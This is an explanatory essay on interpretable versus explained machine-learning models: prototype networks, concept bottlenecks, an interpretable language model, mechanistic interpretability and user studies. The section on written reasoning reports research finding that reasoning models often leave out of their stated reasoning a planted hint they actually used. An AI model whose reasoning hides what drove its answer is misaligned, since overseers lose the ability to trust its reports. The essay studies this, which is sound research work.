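|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay's head | 0.02 | 3.93 | 1.1 | 4.32 |
| Blue jay's wing | 0.10 | 2.40 | 0.9 | 2.16 |
| Florida jay's head | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| Florida jay's wing | 0.05 | 3.04 | 0.8 | 2.43 |

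The blue jay gets 6.48 points and the Florida jay 3.53. A standard formula converts the difference into a 95% probability of a blue jay. A reader can also see that the prediction depends on the head. The wing counts slightly more towards the Florida jay, so if a branch hid the head and both head scores fell to zero, the model would predict a Florida jay.

A saliency map might also have highlighted the head and the wing, but it would not have shown which stored examples the network compared them with or how many points each comparison added.

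Training has three stages. The program first adjusts the image network and the prototypes together, so that patches from a species end up close to its own prototypes and far from those of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that people can look at it. Finally, it adjusts the weights between prototypes and species, pushing the weights between each prototype and every other species towards zero. This makes the model rely less on reasoning such as "this is a jay because it doesn't look like a sparrow".

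### Accuracy on birds and cars

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the ordinary networks from which they built it, using photographs cropped to the bird:

| Base network | Ordinary version | Prototype version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
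| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

Rudin says the prototype networks are about as accurate as the originals. That is fair for some of them, but the only two that improved on their originals were based on the weakest ordinary networks. The best ordinary network is 2.1 points more accurate than the best prototype network, and turning ResNet-152 into a prototype network increases its mistakes by almost a fifth.

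Adding up the scores of three prototype networks raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of one of the better black boxes of the time. Combining ordinary networks usually makes them more accurate too, so the comparison isn't quite like with like. The combined model also has 30 prototypes for each species instead of ten, so a person has more to read.

Later prototype networks have come closer to the best black boxes. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, tried to correct a fault called prototype collapse, in which several prototypes for a species describe the same spot, such as the beak, and may leave out others, such as the wings. Their model, AMP, represents each prototype as a list of numbers, or vector, and forces the vectors for each species to be at right angles to each other, so they can't all become the same.

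With ResNet-50 as the base network, AMP classified 88.4% of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 84.0% for the original ProtoPNet and 89.2% for the best black box in the comparison. When classifying cars into 196 models, AMP scored 92.0% and the same black box 93.6%. Jia and colleagues were testing their own model, so the comparison may favour it. Even so, these results support Rudin's claim that constraining an image network need not reduce its accuracy much.

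### What looks similar to a network

According to *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of research on these models, people regard ProtoPNet as interpretable because its final layer is a simple weighted sum, its predictions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data.

The weighted sum is as easy to check as a points table, but the numbers that go into it are harder to check. A judge can look up whether a man has two prior arrests, but a birdwatcher can't check that the similarity between two wings is 3.04, because that number comes from an image network with millions of weights. She can only look at the two pictures and guess what they have in common.

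Her guess will be right only if the network and people find the same things similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021). They trained three ProtoPNets on the bird photographs, then altered correctly classified pictures so that a prototype would match a different part of the picture. They changed each pixel by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale, too little for people to notice. In one example, the prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than the real head had received before the change, and the network still classified the picture correctly.

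Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often this worked for two of the networks, using 200 photographs for each. They moved at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 99.5% of the photographs for one network and 93.0% for the other.

In another experiment, they saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files. Compression leaves traces that people barely notice, and these revealed which half of the species a bird belonged to. The networks correctly identified the birds in 80% to 82% of test photographs when the same 100 species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% when none were. The networks had evidently learned to use the traces, but their explanations showed heads and wings.

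Moving a prototype to the stomach requires somebody to tamper with the picture. The JPEG fault is more worrying because it could arise by accident, for example if a hospital photographed most malignant moles with one camera and most harmless ones with another. It also counts against Rudin's claim that a fault like the pneumonia network's would never have gone unnoticed in an interpretable model. A prototype network might well have revealed the printed word "portable", because one of its prototypes could have been a patch containing the word. But it can hide a clue that is spread across the whole picture, just as a saliency map can.

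Baniecki and Biecek (2025) made the same point in *Birds look like cars* with a newer prototype network, ProtoViT. They replaced all its bird prototypes with patches from photographs of cars and trained it a little further. Its accuracy at recognising birds fell by only 1.5 to 6.7 percentage points, depending on the base network. One of its explanations matched a bird's eye to a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

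Anyone who saw the headlight would know something was wrong, so the explanation at least exposes this fault. But Baniecki and Biecek also tried patches from 13 bird species that the network was not meant to recognise. Accuracy fell by 1.6 to 4.8 points, and few users would have noticed anything odd about the pictures. A convincing set of prototypes is therefore weak evidence that the network compares birds the way its user imagines.

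ProtoPNet does predict by adding up those similarity scores, so none of this makes its explanations unfaithful in the sense used for surrogates. But a person who sees the two pictures can supply a reason for the score that the network doesn't use.

### Repairs

Hoffmann and colleagues tried two remedies. Training the networks on deliberately altered pictures reduced the success rate of the stomach experiment from 99.5% to 34.0% for one network and from 93.0% to 27.0% for the other. But the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 20 percentage points, to 56.3% and 58.8%.

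The JPEG fault was much easier to reduce. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of the training pictures for every species, compression traces no longer indicated the species. The networks then classified 76% to 78% of uncompressed photographs correctly, and their similarity scores became steadier, though some of the problem remained. But this remedy only helps someone who already suspects compression, and an engineer who doesn't know that two cameras were involved won't think to correct for them.

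Other researchers have changed how the networks learn their prototypes. PIP-Net, which Baniecki and Biecek describe, trains on two altered versions of the same picture and is rewarded for giving both the same prototypes. This discourages it from relying on details that the alterations change. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) presents a method that lets users split a prototype that mixes different things. On computer-generated birds, the method divided one such prototype into two, one for a red wing with a leg and one for a leg alone.

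*OPAL* (2026) mentions LucidPPN, which tries to separate a bird's colour from its shape so that users know which of them produced a match. Users can't tell this from the two pictures alone. However, LucidPPN depends on another neural network to find the parts of the bird. Even AMP scored only moderately higher than ProtoPNet on Jia and colleagues' measure of how stable explanations are, with 49.2 against 42.0 on the bird photographs.

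### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model tries to avoid the guessing by giving the intermediate steps names. It first estimates a list of concepts that people have chosen, such as "has a crest" or "has a black collar", and then predicts the species from that list alone:

photograph → concepts → species

Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the species, and penalises mistakes in either. If the last step is a weighted sum, a user can see how much each concept contributed. She can also correct a concept. If the model missed a crest because of bad light, she can change that entry to "yes" and see whether the predicted species changes.

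Baniecki and Biecek point out that their trick with the cars would not work on these models, because the labels give each concept a definite meaning. But somebody has to choose the concepts and label the training pictures with them. If the list omits a feature that distinguishes two species, the model will either confuse the two or pass the missing information through the bottleneck in some other way.

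The second possibility is called concept leakage. A concept is supposed to be a simple fact, but the model passes it on as a decimal number, and the decimals can carry extra information. Blue jays and northern cardinals both have crests, but suppose the model gives "has a crest" a value of 0.90 for blue jays and 0.80 for cardinals. A user would take both to mean yes. But if the last step multiplies the value by 100 and subtracts 85, the result is +5 for a blue jay and −5 for a cardinal. The explanation would attribute the prediction to the crest, although both birds have one.

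Rounding every concept to yes or no would stop this leak. Comparing the model's accuracy before and after rounding would roughly show how much it had relied on the decimals. Other leaks could survive, because a model that learns both steps together can make mistakes about a concept in a pattern that helps the final prediction. For example, it might mark cardinals as having no crest. A user would have to check the concepts against the photographs to catch that mistake.

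*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) argues that all concept bottleneck models lack a way to check whether a learned concept matches what people mean by it. It proposes tying each concept to pictures of prototypical parts. This sensibly combines ProtoPNet's unnamed pictures with the named concepts of bottleneck models, which have no pictures. But even a correctly named picture doesn't show everything the network has encoded in the concept's score.

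### A language model with named concepts

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are large language models, so Rudin's argument would matter much more if somebody could build an interpretable one that was as capable. A language model writes text by repeatedly scoring each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It computes the scores using billions of weights, which nobody can read as they would read a rule list.

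In August 2026, a team at the company Guide Labs published the most ambitious attempt so far to constrain such a model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights. One of the team, Julius Adebayo, also led the tests of saliency maps on randomised networks. The model comes with three kinds of attribution:

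- Input attribution measures how much the score of an output word falls when the model no longer sees a given word of the input.
- Concept attribution divides the score of an output word among labelled concepts, such as a topic or a tone.
- Training-data attribution retrieves the training passages that the model represents most similarly to its output.

The concept attribution works like the last step of a concept bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues put a layer of concepts just before the model's output, so that the score of each word is a sum:

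score of a word = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder

In an invented example, the word "goalkeeper" might score 6.0, of which 3.2 comes from the concept "football", 1.3 from "sports reporting" and 1.5 from the remainder. The labelled concepts would account for 75% of the score. The remainder is necessary because no list of concepts covers everything in a text. If it became too large, the sum would still be exact but would explain very little, so training penalises the model for relying on it.

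Steerling-8B's input attribution avoids SHAP's problem of testing improbable combinations of features. The model was trained to restore words hidden at random, so hiding one more word produces an input similar to those in its training.

Madsen and colleagues make a weaker claim about the training-data attribution, which they say measures similarity, not causation. A journalist who found her article at the top of the list could conclude that the model represents the article and the output similarly, but not that the output would have been different had the model not been trained on her article.

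### Who labelled the concepts?

Training Steerling-8B required a trillion words of text with concept labels, far more than people could label by hand. Madsen and colleagues used another language model, with 24 billion weights, to attach about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. They grouped these tags into more than 33,000 concepts, then trained another model to label the rest of the text.

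The names in an explanation therefore come from black boxes. Madsen and colleagues checked the labels with an automatic judge and, on smaller samples, with people, who gave slightly higher ratings. But they counted a label as successful if it scored at least 2 out of 5, meaning the concept was at least minimally present in the passage. That standard is reasonable for collecting as many concepts as possible, but low for an explanation somebody might rely on. They also separately studied whether people recognise the concepts, because a language model can invent a fluent name for a group of passages that have nothing in common.

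Leakage can occur here too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Removing the concept would still change the score by exactly the stated amount, but the label would be incomplete. An employer who used such a model to sort job applications might discriminate against women while the explanations mentioned only sport. Training is meant to prevent this by keeping each concept close to its labels, but it cannot guarantee that no other information gets in.

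### How capable is it?

Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens of text, followed by another 150 billion with more code and mathematics. They compared it with open models of similar size that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. On average, Steerling-8B's benchmark results were within about 10% of theirs.

This comparison can't show how much the concepts reduce performance, because the model might have done worse simply because it had less training. Madsen and colleagues therefore also trained series of smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the layer caused a small disadvantage that stayed the same as scale increased. The larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. The concept layer accounts for 4% of the weights in Steerling-8B,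 and the researchers expect that share to fall below 1% in the largest models.

If these trends continue, constraining a language model in this way would reduce its capability only slightly. But the model's developers made the measurements themselves, and the trends end at 8 billion weights. They compared the model with open models of about the same size, not with the strongest systems of 2026. Nobody has yet demonstrated an interpretable model as capable as those systems, and the prediction that one is possible is extrapolated from smaller models.

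It's also doubtful how far Steerling-8B counts as interpretable in Rudin's sense. Its designers constrained its form, and its explanations are part of its calculation, but the concept layer comes after a large and otherwise ordinary network. A user can see that "football" added 3.2 to the score of "goalkeeper", but not how the network classified the text as being about football or whether that classification was well founded. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that people can understand the entire model. On Rudin's spectrum, it is a partially interpretable model, much closer to ProtoPNet than to a five-line points table.

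### Fewer connections

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make the whole calculation easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit is connected to only a few others. For simple tasks, they then removed every part that the task didn't need, and the remaining "circuit" was often small enough for a person to trace from input to output.

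This applies Rudin's idea of sparsity to the inside of a network and, unlike a concept layer, constrains every step. Making the weights sparser considerably reduced the models' capability. Larger models combined capability and interpretability better, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Steerling-8B has hundreds of times as many weights. Judging by these two projects, making every step traceable still greatly limits a network's capability and size, while naming only the last step seems to limit them little.

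### Mechanistic interpretability is post-hoc

Most research on the inside of language models doesn't constrain them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take a trained network and try to work out what its parts compute. Despite the name, this is post-hoc explanation by Rudin's definitions, because it uses a separate procedure to explain a finished model that nobody designed to be interpretable.

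One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first network's internal signals into learned features, only a few of which are active at once, as in XNNTab. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and name it. One well-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Another tool is the probe, a simple model trained to predict a fact, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the network's internal signals.

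Madsen and colleagues criticise these tools along with LIME-style methods. They say that each can succeed in principle, but that ordinary training gives no guarantee that it will:

- A probe shows that a fact can be read from the network's signals. The network may never use that fact.
- A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct signals, so its features need not be the ones with which the network calculates its answer.
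- A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while people usually want to know what happens if a word disappears altogether.
- Most methods that remove words create unfamiliar inputs, as SHAP does.

Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that training a sparse autoencoder twice from different random starting points produces different features. Random versions also did as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests. These results are a serious objection to treating the features as the concepts the network itself uses. The problem resembles the disagreement between LIME and SHAP, since a user would get a different explanation depending on which autoencoder someone trained.

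Madsen and colleagues add that even a faithful explanation describes only one of many equally good models that training could have produced. They claim an advantage here because every model trained by their method shares the same list of concepts, but the explanations could still differ. One model could attribute a word mostly to "football" and another could attribute the same word mostly to "sports reporting", and a user would be no better able to choose between them than between two rule lists.

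A missing guarantee also doesn't show that a particular explanation is wrong. Guide Labs sells the alternative to post-hoc methods, so it has a reason to stress their weaknesses. But the argument does establish that people need to test a post-hoc explanation of a network before relying on it.

### Changing the inside of a network

Mechanistic interpretability can test its accounts against a model's internals, which surrogate models can't do. In the lending example, the black box refused people with low incomes, while a surrogate with 90% fidelity explained the refusals by whether people rented. The surrogate's rule doesn't correspond to anything inside the black box, so it can be tested only by comparing the two models' outputs.

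Suppose the black box is a neural network, and researchers think one of its internal signals represents low income and causes the refusals. They can run the network on a refused applicant, replace that signal's value with the one it has for a well-paid applicant, and let the rest of the network finish its calculation. If the refusal becomes an approval, the signal does affect the decision; otherwise, their account is wrong or incomplete.

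This is called a causal intervention. Rerunning the model with a higher income would also show that income matters, but an intervention tests a claim about how the network uses income. People can't follow the whole computation of a black box, but an intervention makes faithfulness easier to check because it lets them test whether one part does what an explanation says.

Madsen and colleagues turn the idea into a condition. The explanation has to predict the effect of a change before anybody makes it, and the prediction has to be close enough:

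|observed change − predicted change| ≤ tolerance

If the concept "football" contributes 3.2 to a score of 6.0 for "goalkeeper", removing it should lower the score to 2.8. This holds automatically in Steerling-8B because the score is a sum. In an ordinary network, later layers may partly compensate for the missing signal. If the score fell only to 5.0, the claim that "football" contributed 3.2 would fail this test.

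An intervention can mislead in the same way as SHAP if researchers overwrite a signal with a value that never occurs in practice. They might then learn how the network behaves when it breaks rather than how it normally works. An intervention also can't confirm that a concept is named correctly. The concept that combines sport and gender, despite its name, would pass the test because changing it has the predicted effect. A successful test covers only one part of the network, so it doesn't show what else contributed to the decision.

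Researchers also need access to the network's internals. Anyone with enough computing power can make these changes to an openly published model, but a defendant who wants to challenge a secret score can't, and neither can a customer who uses a language model through a company's website.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text doesn't quite fit Rudin's category of post-hoc explanation, because the model itself produces it, and does so before the answer. The text is also part of the calculation, since the model uses what it has written so far to produce the next word. But ordinary training doesn't force the text to mention everything that influenced the answer, so the text isn't a reliable account of how the model reached it.

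In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning mentions a hint they used. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had evidently used the hint, and they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

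Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The hints were also artificial, and a model may report its reasons more fully when a problem is too hard to solve without writing down the steps. Still, a reader would usually not have learned from those explanations what changed the answer, and Chen and colleagues could tell only because they had planted the hint.

Interventions can help here too, and a user who can edit the model's reasoning doesn't need access to its weights. The user can delete a step or reverse its conclusion, then let the model continue. If the final answer never changes, the model didn't need that step, however convincing it looked. But this tests only the reasons the model wrote down, so it would not have revealed a hint that the text left out.

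## Do people understand interpretable models better?

A designer can constrain a model's form without testing whether anybody understands it. Rudin assumes that judges, doctors and borrowers will be better off with a model they can read. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by giving people the same task with different models. The results depend on whether people are trying to predict a model's output, follow its advice or catch its mistakes.

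### Apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

Some participants had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others had one that used those two features and six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Half of each group saw the model's weights and half saw only its predictions. Everybody saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models made the same rounded predictions for all but one apartment. Any difference in behaviour should therefore come from how the researchers presented the model.

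In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then went through 12 more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured two distances:

simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess of that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − participant's own estimate of the price|

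People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, but people who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind those who saw none. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, but the pattern appeared in both experiments that measured it. Apparently, a readable model also has to be short for people to predict what it will do.

Seeing a short model did not make people better at following good advice. For ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they should have stayed close to it. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights deviated from it about as much as those who had the eight-feature black box. In the third experiment, the researchers asked for an estimate before and after people saw the prediction, and calculated:

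weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who raises their estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after the model predicts $1 million has a weight of 0.5. The weights again did not differ significantly between the short, open model and the long black box.

Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The table compares how well people corrected this error when they could see the models' weights and when they couldn't.

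| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Worse at correcting the price if they saw the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical American ones | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | Two-feature models only | Yes |
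| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message said the apartment was unusual | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from the odd combination of rooms. The effect of the warning fits this explanation, but the fourth experiment used only the short models, whose two weights are not much to take in. Seeing $350,000 per bathroom might also give people a reason to believe the high price. The researchers had considered a similar possibility beforehand, that people might follow a model more closely because they understood how it worked.

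This result goes against Rudin's view that interpretable models make mistakes easier to notice. But it comes from one kind of model and one topic, and the participants were not experts. An estate agent would probably notice, without being warned, that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is unusual.

### Schools and houses

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested people who knew something about the subject: 168 who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. The school staff used models that predict whether a Portuguese student will fail, so that the school can offer tutoring. The real estate workers used models that predict whether a house in King County, Washington, is worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors know which houses to examine.

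Each participant worked with one black box and one interpretable model, in random order. The black box was a random forest, with or without a SHAP chart. The interpretable model was either a linear regression, shown as a formula, or a decision tree, shown as a diagram. Participants predicted each model's output for one student or house and named the feature most important to that model overall.

Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models on either task in either field. Participants in both fields rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

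Participants had particular trouble with decision trees. Many made the natural mistake of choosing the feature in the top question as the most important, but a feature that appears in several lower questions can affect more predictions. Of the 76 real-estate workers who answered about a tree, 30 chose one feature, 24 another and 20 a third, so fewer than 40% can have been right. With the linear regression, 71 of 84 chose the same feature.

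Every participant in this experiment, including those given a black box, received a list showing how important each feature was to the model overall. That list alone was enough to answer the question about the most important feature. The experiment therefore tested whether adding a formula, a tree diagram or a SHAP chart to the list helped, and for these tasks it mostly did not. The results can't show that people understand a black box they have been told nothing about.

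Bell and colleagues also had only 160 answers for each kind of model in each field, so they could easily have missed a true difference of a few percentage points. They admit that some people misread the question about importance and answered it for the individual student or house.

They also compared the models' accuracy and concluded that a black box may be both the most accurate model and the easiest to understand. The best black box and the best interpretable model were only about a point apart in overall accuracy. The largest gap was in housing, where they assumed that assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. Of the houses the best black box put in its top quarter, 85% were above the price limit, compared with 78% for the best interpretable model. But that black box was XGBoost, which no participant used. The random forest in the survey scored 78%, the same as the decision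 tree.

### Photographs of birds

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared three interpretable image models with an explained black box in 19 studies, each with 50 online participants. The black box was an ordinary network with GradCAM saliency maps. The interpretable models were ProtoPNet; BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of a picture; and ProtoTree, a decision tree that checks whether certain prototypes are present. Most of the studies used photographs of birds. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

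In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct:

| Model | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box with GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

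A useful explanation would make people believe the correct predictions and doubt the wrong ones, so the last column should be large. ProtoPNet and BagNet did better than the saliency maps, which gives Rudin some support, but people still believed more than half of the two models' wrong predictions.

In the other task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the right one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. This time GradCAM's saliency maps did best. When the network had classified the photograph correctly, people picked the right species 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the network was wrong, GradCAM's figure fell to 26.4%, close to chance, so the maps gave almost no help when people most needed it. Kim and colleagues did not test the two prototype models on misclassified photographs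 in this task.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study design for hiding the similarity scores and sorting the prototypes by species, which is not how many of these networks reach a prediction. This matters for ProtoPNet's 54.5% because, with the scores and weights, participants could have added up the points and found the network's choice, which was always correct on those photographs. But the same sum would have led them to the wrong species whenever the network was wrong.

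The participants also judged similarity differently from the models. Their ratings of how well a prototype matched a picture had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple practice decision tree correctly, so their difficulty was with comparing prototypes and pictures rather than with following a tree, as Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments with ProtoPNet had suggested.

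Finally, Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before people preferred it. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% for high-risk ones, such as self-driving cars. People evidently value explanations highly, but these participants had just struggled to tell right predictions from wrong ones even with explanations, so their preference is poor evidence that explanations help.

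These three projects leave much of Rudin's assumption untested. None of them used a points table or a rule list. The participants were new to the models and spent only about 7 to 14 minutes on average with the image models and about 9 or 10 minutes in Bell and colleagues' surveys. A direct test would give doctors or judges a points table and an equally accurate explained black box, then compare their decisions over several months.

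### Transparency and comprehension

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, offer a general reason why readable models may not help. They argue that transparency is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient:

1. A transparent model makes information about its workings available.
2. Somebody still has to find the relevant part and draw the right conclusion from it.
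3. Doing so takes knowledge of the subject and of how such models work.
4. A model can therefore be clear to its engineers and to specialists but not to anyone else.

They cite the mistake about the top of the decision tree as an example. The diagram hid nothing, and people still misread it.

Size matters too. A tree with 5,000 end points is as transparent as one with five, but nobody could take it in. Sokol and Vogt point out that a program can extract the part that a person needs. For a refused borrower, it could find her end point in the tree, compare it with a neighbouring one where the answer is yes, and report that one missed payment fewer would have been enough. Unlike a surrogate's account of a black box, this explanation comes straight from the model's own rules, so it is true of the model. (It is also an explanation that a separate procedure produces afterwards, which raises a question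 about Rudin's distinction.)

Their argument therefore damages Rudin's less than it first seems to. It shows that publishing a model is not enough to make people understand it, but a transparent model is still a reliable source of simpler explanations for people who can't read all of it.

Practice may also help people get past the limit of about seven items. Sokol and Vogt note that repeated exposure lets people combine several items into one familiar unit. A nurse who uses a score every day could probably handle more items than someone who sees it for ten minutes.

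### Who has to understand the model?

*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) sorts explanations by user and purpose. Three kinds of user matter most for Rudin's argument: the auditor who checks a model, the professional who makes decisions with it, and the person the decision affects.

Auditors have the most to gain from a readable model. In reply to the disappointing experiments, a defender of interpretable models can argue that people benefit from an expert's check even if they never read the model themselves. In the apartment study, for example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their misleading apartments by reading the model's weights and noticing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box. A tester could have found the same fault in a black box by submitting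 strange apartments, but only if she thought to try extra bathrooms.

Even an expert can draw the wrong conclusion from a readable model. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, generated artificial data in which three features directly affected the outcome. They trained one additive model on those three features and another with a related feature in place of one of them. The models' errors were nearly the same, 0.528 and 0.539, but the second model had a curve for a feature with no direct effect on the outcome.

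An auditor who wants to know what the model does can still trust the curves. But she can't infer from them what causes the outcome, and a flat curve for nationality doesn't rule out discrimination by a lender. If nationality is closely related to another feature, such as years at the current address, that feature's curve could affect decisions in much the same way as a curve for nationality would. She would have to check how the features are related as well as read the model.

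The evidence is much less favourable for professionals. Participants who could see the model's workings were no better at following good advice, and in three of the four apartment experiments they were worse at correcting bad advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first and hiding the workings until users ask for them. All three would work with an interpretable model, and the first two would work equally well with a black box. But if the workings are hidden, a doctor who doesn't ask for them won't see which facts about her patient the score leaves out.

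The person affected by a decision mostly needs to check one result and contest it if it is wrong. The most relevant finding here is that people were best at predicting the output of a short, open model. A defendant who can work out his own score will notice if the court's figure is different, perhaps because a clerk mistyped his record. The poor results for the eight-feature model are less discouraging in this case, because a defendant with a calculator and several days to prepare is in a better position than a study participant paid $2.50 to judge a series of apartments.

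A defendant may not have to check his score alone. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) describes three groups of people who use AI in the legal system: officials such as judges and police, lawyers, and those who are subject to the law. A lawyer can recalculate a points score and challenge it for a client who couldn't understand the table, but only if the court gives her the model and the client's recorded answers. A defendant without a lawyer has to rely on what he can read himself.

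## Is the line between interpretable and explainable well drawn?

Researchers disagree about which models deserve to be called interpretable. Experiments can show how well people understand a particular model, but they can't settle that disagreement. Some researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" in almost the opposite way from Rudin. Critics also doubt that her distinction sorts models into two useful groups, whatever the groups are called.

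### Rival definitions

Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models whose form their designers constrained, and uses "explanation" for a second model's account of a black box. Earlier papers used these words differently. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses "interpretability" to cover both transparency (how the model works) and post-hoc explanation (what else people can learn from it). In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define the term broadly enough to include explaining a model.

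The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "explainability" for the mechanism behind an output and "interpretability" for what the output means. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) instead uses "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for its scientific content.

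| Source | Interpretability | Explainability or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin | A constraint on the model's form that makes it useful to someone or true to domain knowledge | A separate model's account of a black box |
| Lipton | Transparency and post-hoc explanation together | One of the two branches of interpretability |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | The ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human | No separate meaning |
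| NIST | The meaning of the output | The mechanism behind the output |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Understanding or approximating a model's inner workings | Connecting those workings to existing scientific knowledge |

These differences can make authors seem to contradict each other when they don't. Gambhir and colleagues write that models which are explainable but not interpretable generally do not exist, although in Rudin's terms an explained black box is such a model. They argue that scientists have to understand some part of a model before they can relate it to physics. But they also count an approximate understanding as interpretability, even one gained by analysing the model after training. They would therefore consider Rudin's explained black boxes partly interpretable, so the disagreement is mostly about words.

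Some authors who side with Rudin don't use her definitions. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) repeat her call for inherently interpretable models. But they say explainable AI outlines why a model made a choice but not how, while interpretable AI outlines how it made the choice but not why its criteria were reasonable.

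Some disagreements are about the models themselves. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) lists random forests among the inherently interpretable models, alongside linear regression and decision trees. Rudin uses them as an example of complicated models that simpler ones can replace. Agreeing on terms would not reconcile these views, because they differ on whether people can follow a model made of, for example, 500 trees.

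### A tree with 1,000 end points

Perhaps the most obvious objection to Rudin's distinction is that readability is a matter of degree. A decision tree with 1,000 end points is open to inspection but unreadable. Lipton concludes that no type of model is intrinsically interpretable, not even linear models, rule lists or trees. He adds that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

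A very small network shows that he is right. Model A outputs 1 only if both of its features are present, and it needs just one unit. The unit adds the two features, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero, so a reader can check all four cases in their head.

Rudin can accept all of this, because her definition of a black box refers to complexity and secrecy, not to the type of model. The enormous tree would be a black box and the one-unit network would not. She also describes a spectrum, and a distinction can be useful without a sharp boundary. Nobody can name the exact number of end points at which a tree becomes unreadable, but a tree with five is clearly readable and one with 1,000 is not. The objection does count against calling whole families of models interpretable. Billa and colleagues avoided this for ordinary decision trees by limiting their depth.

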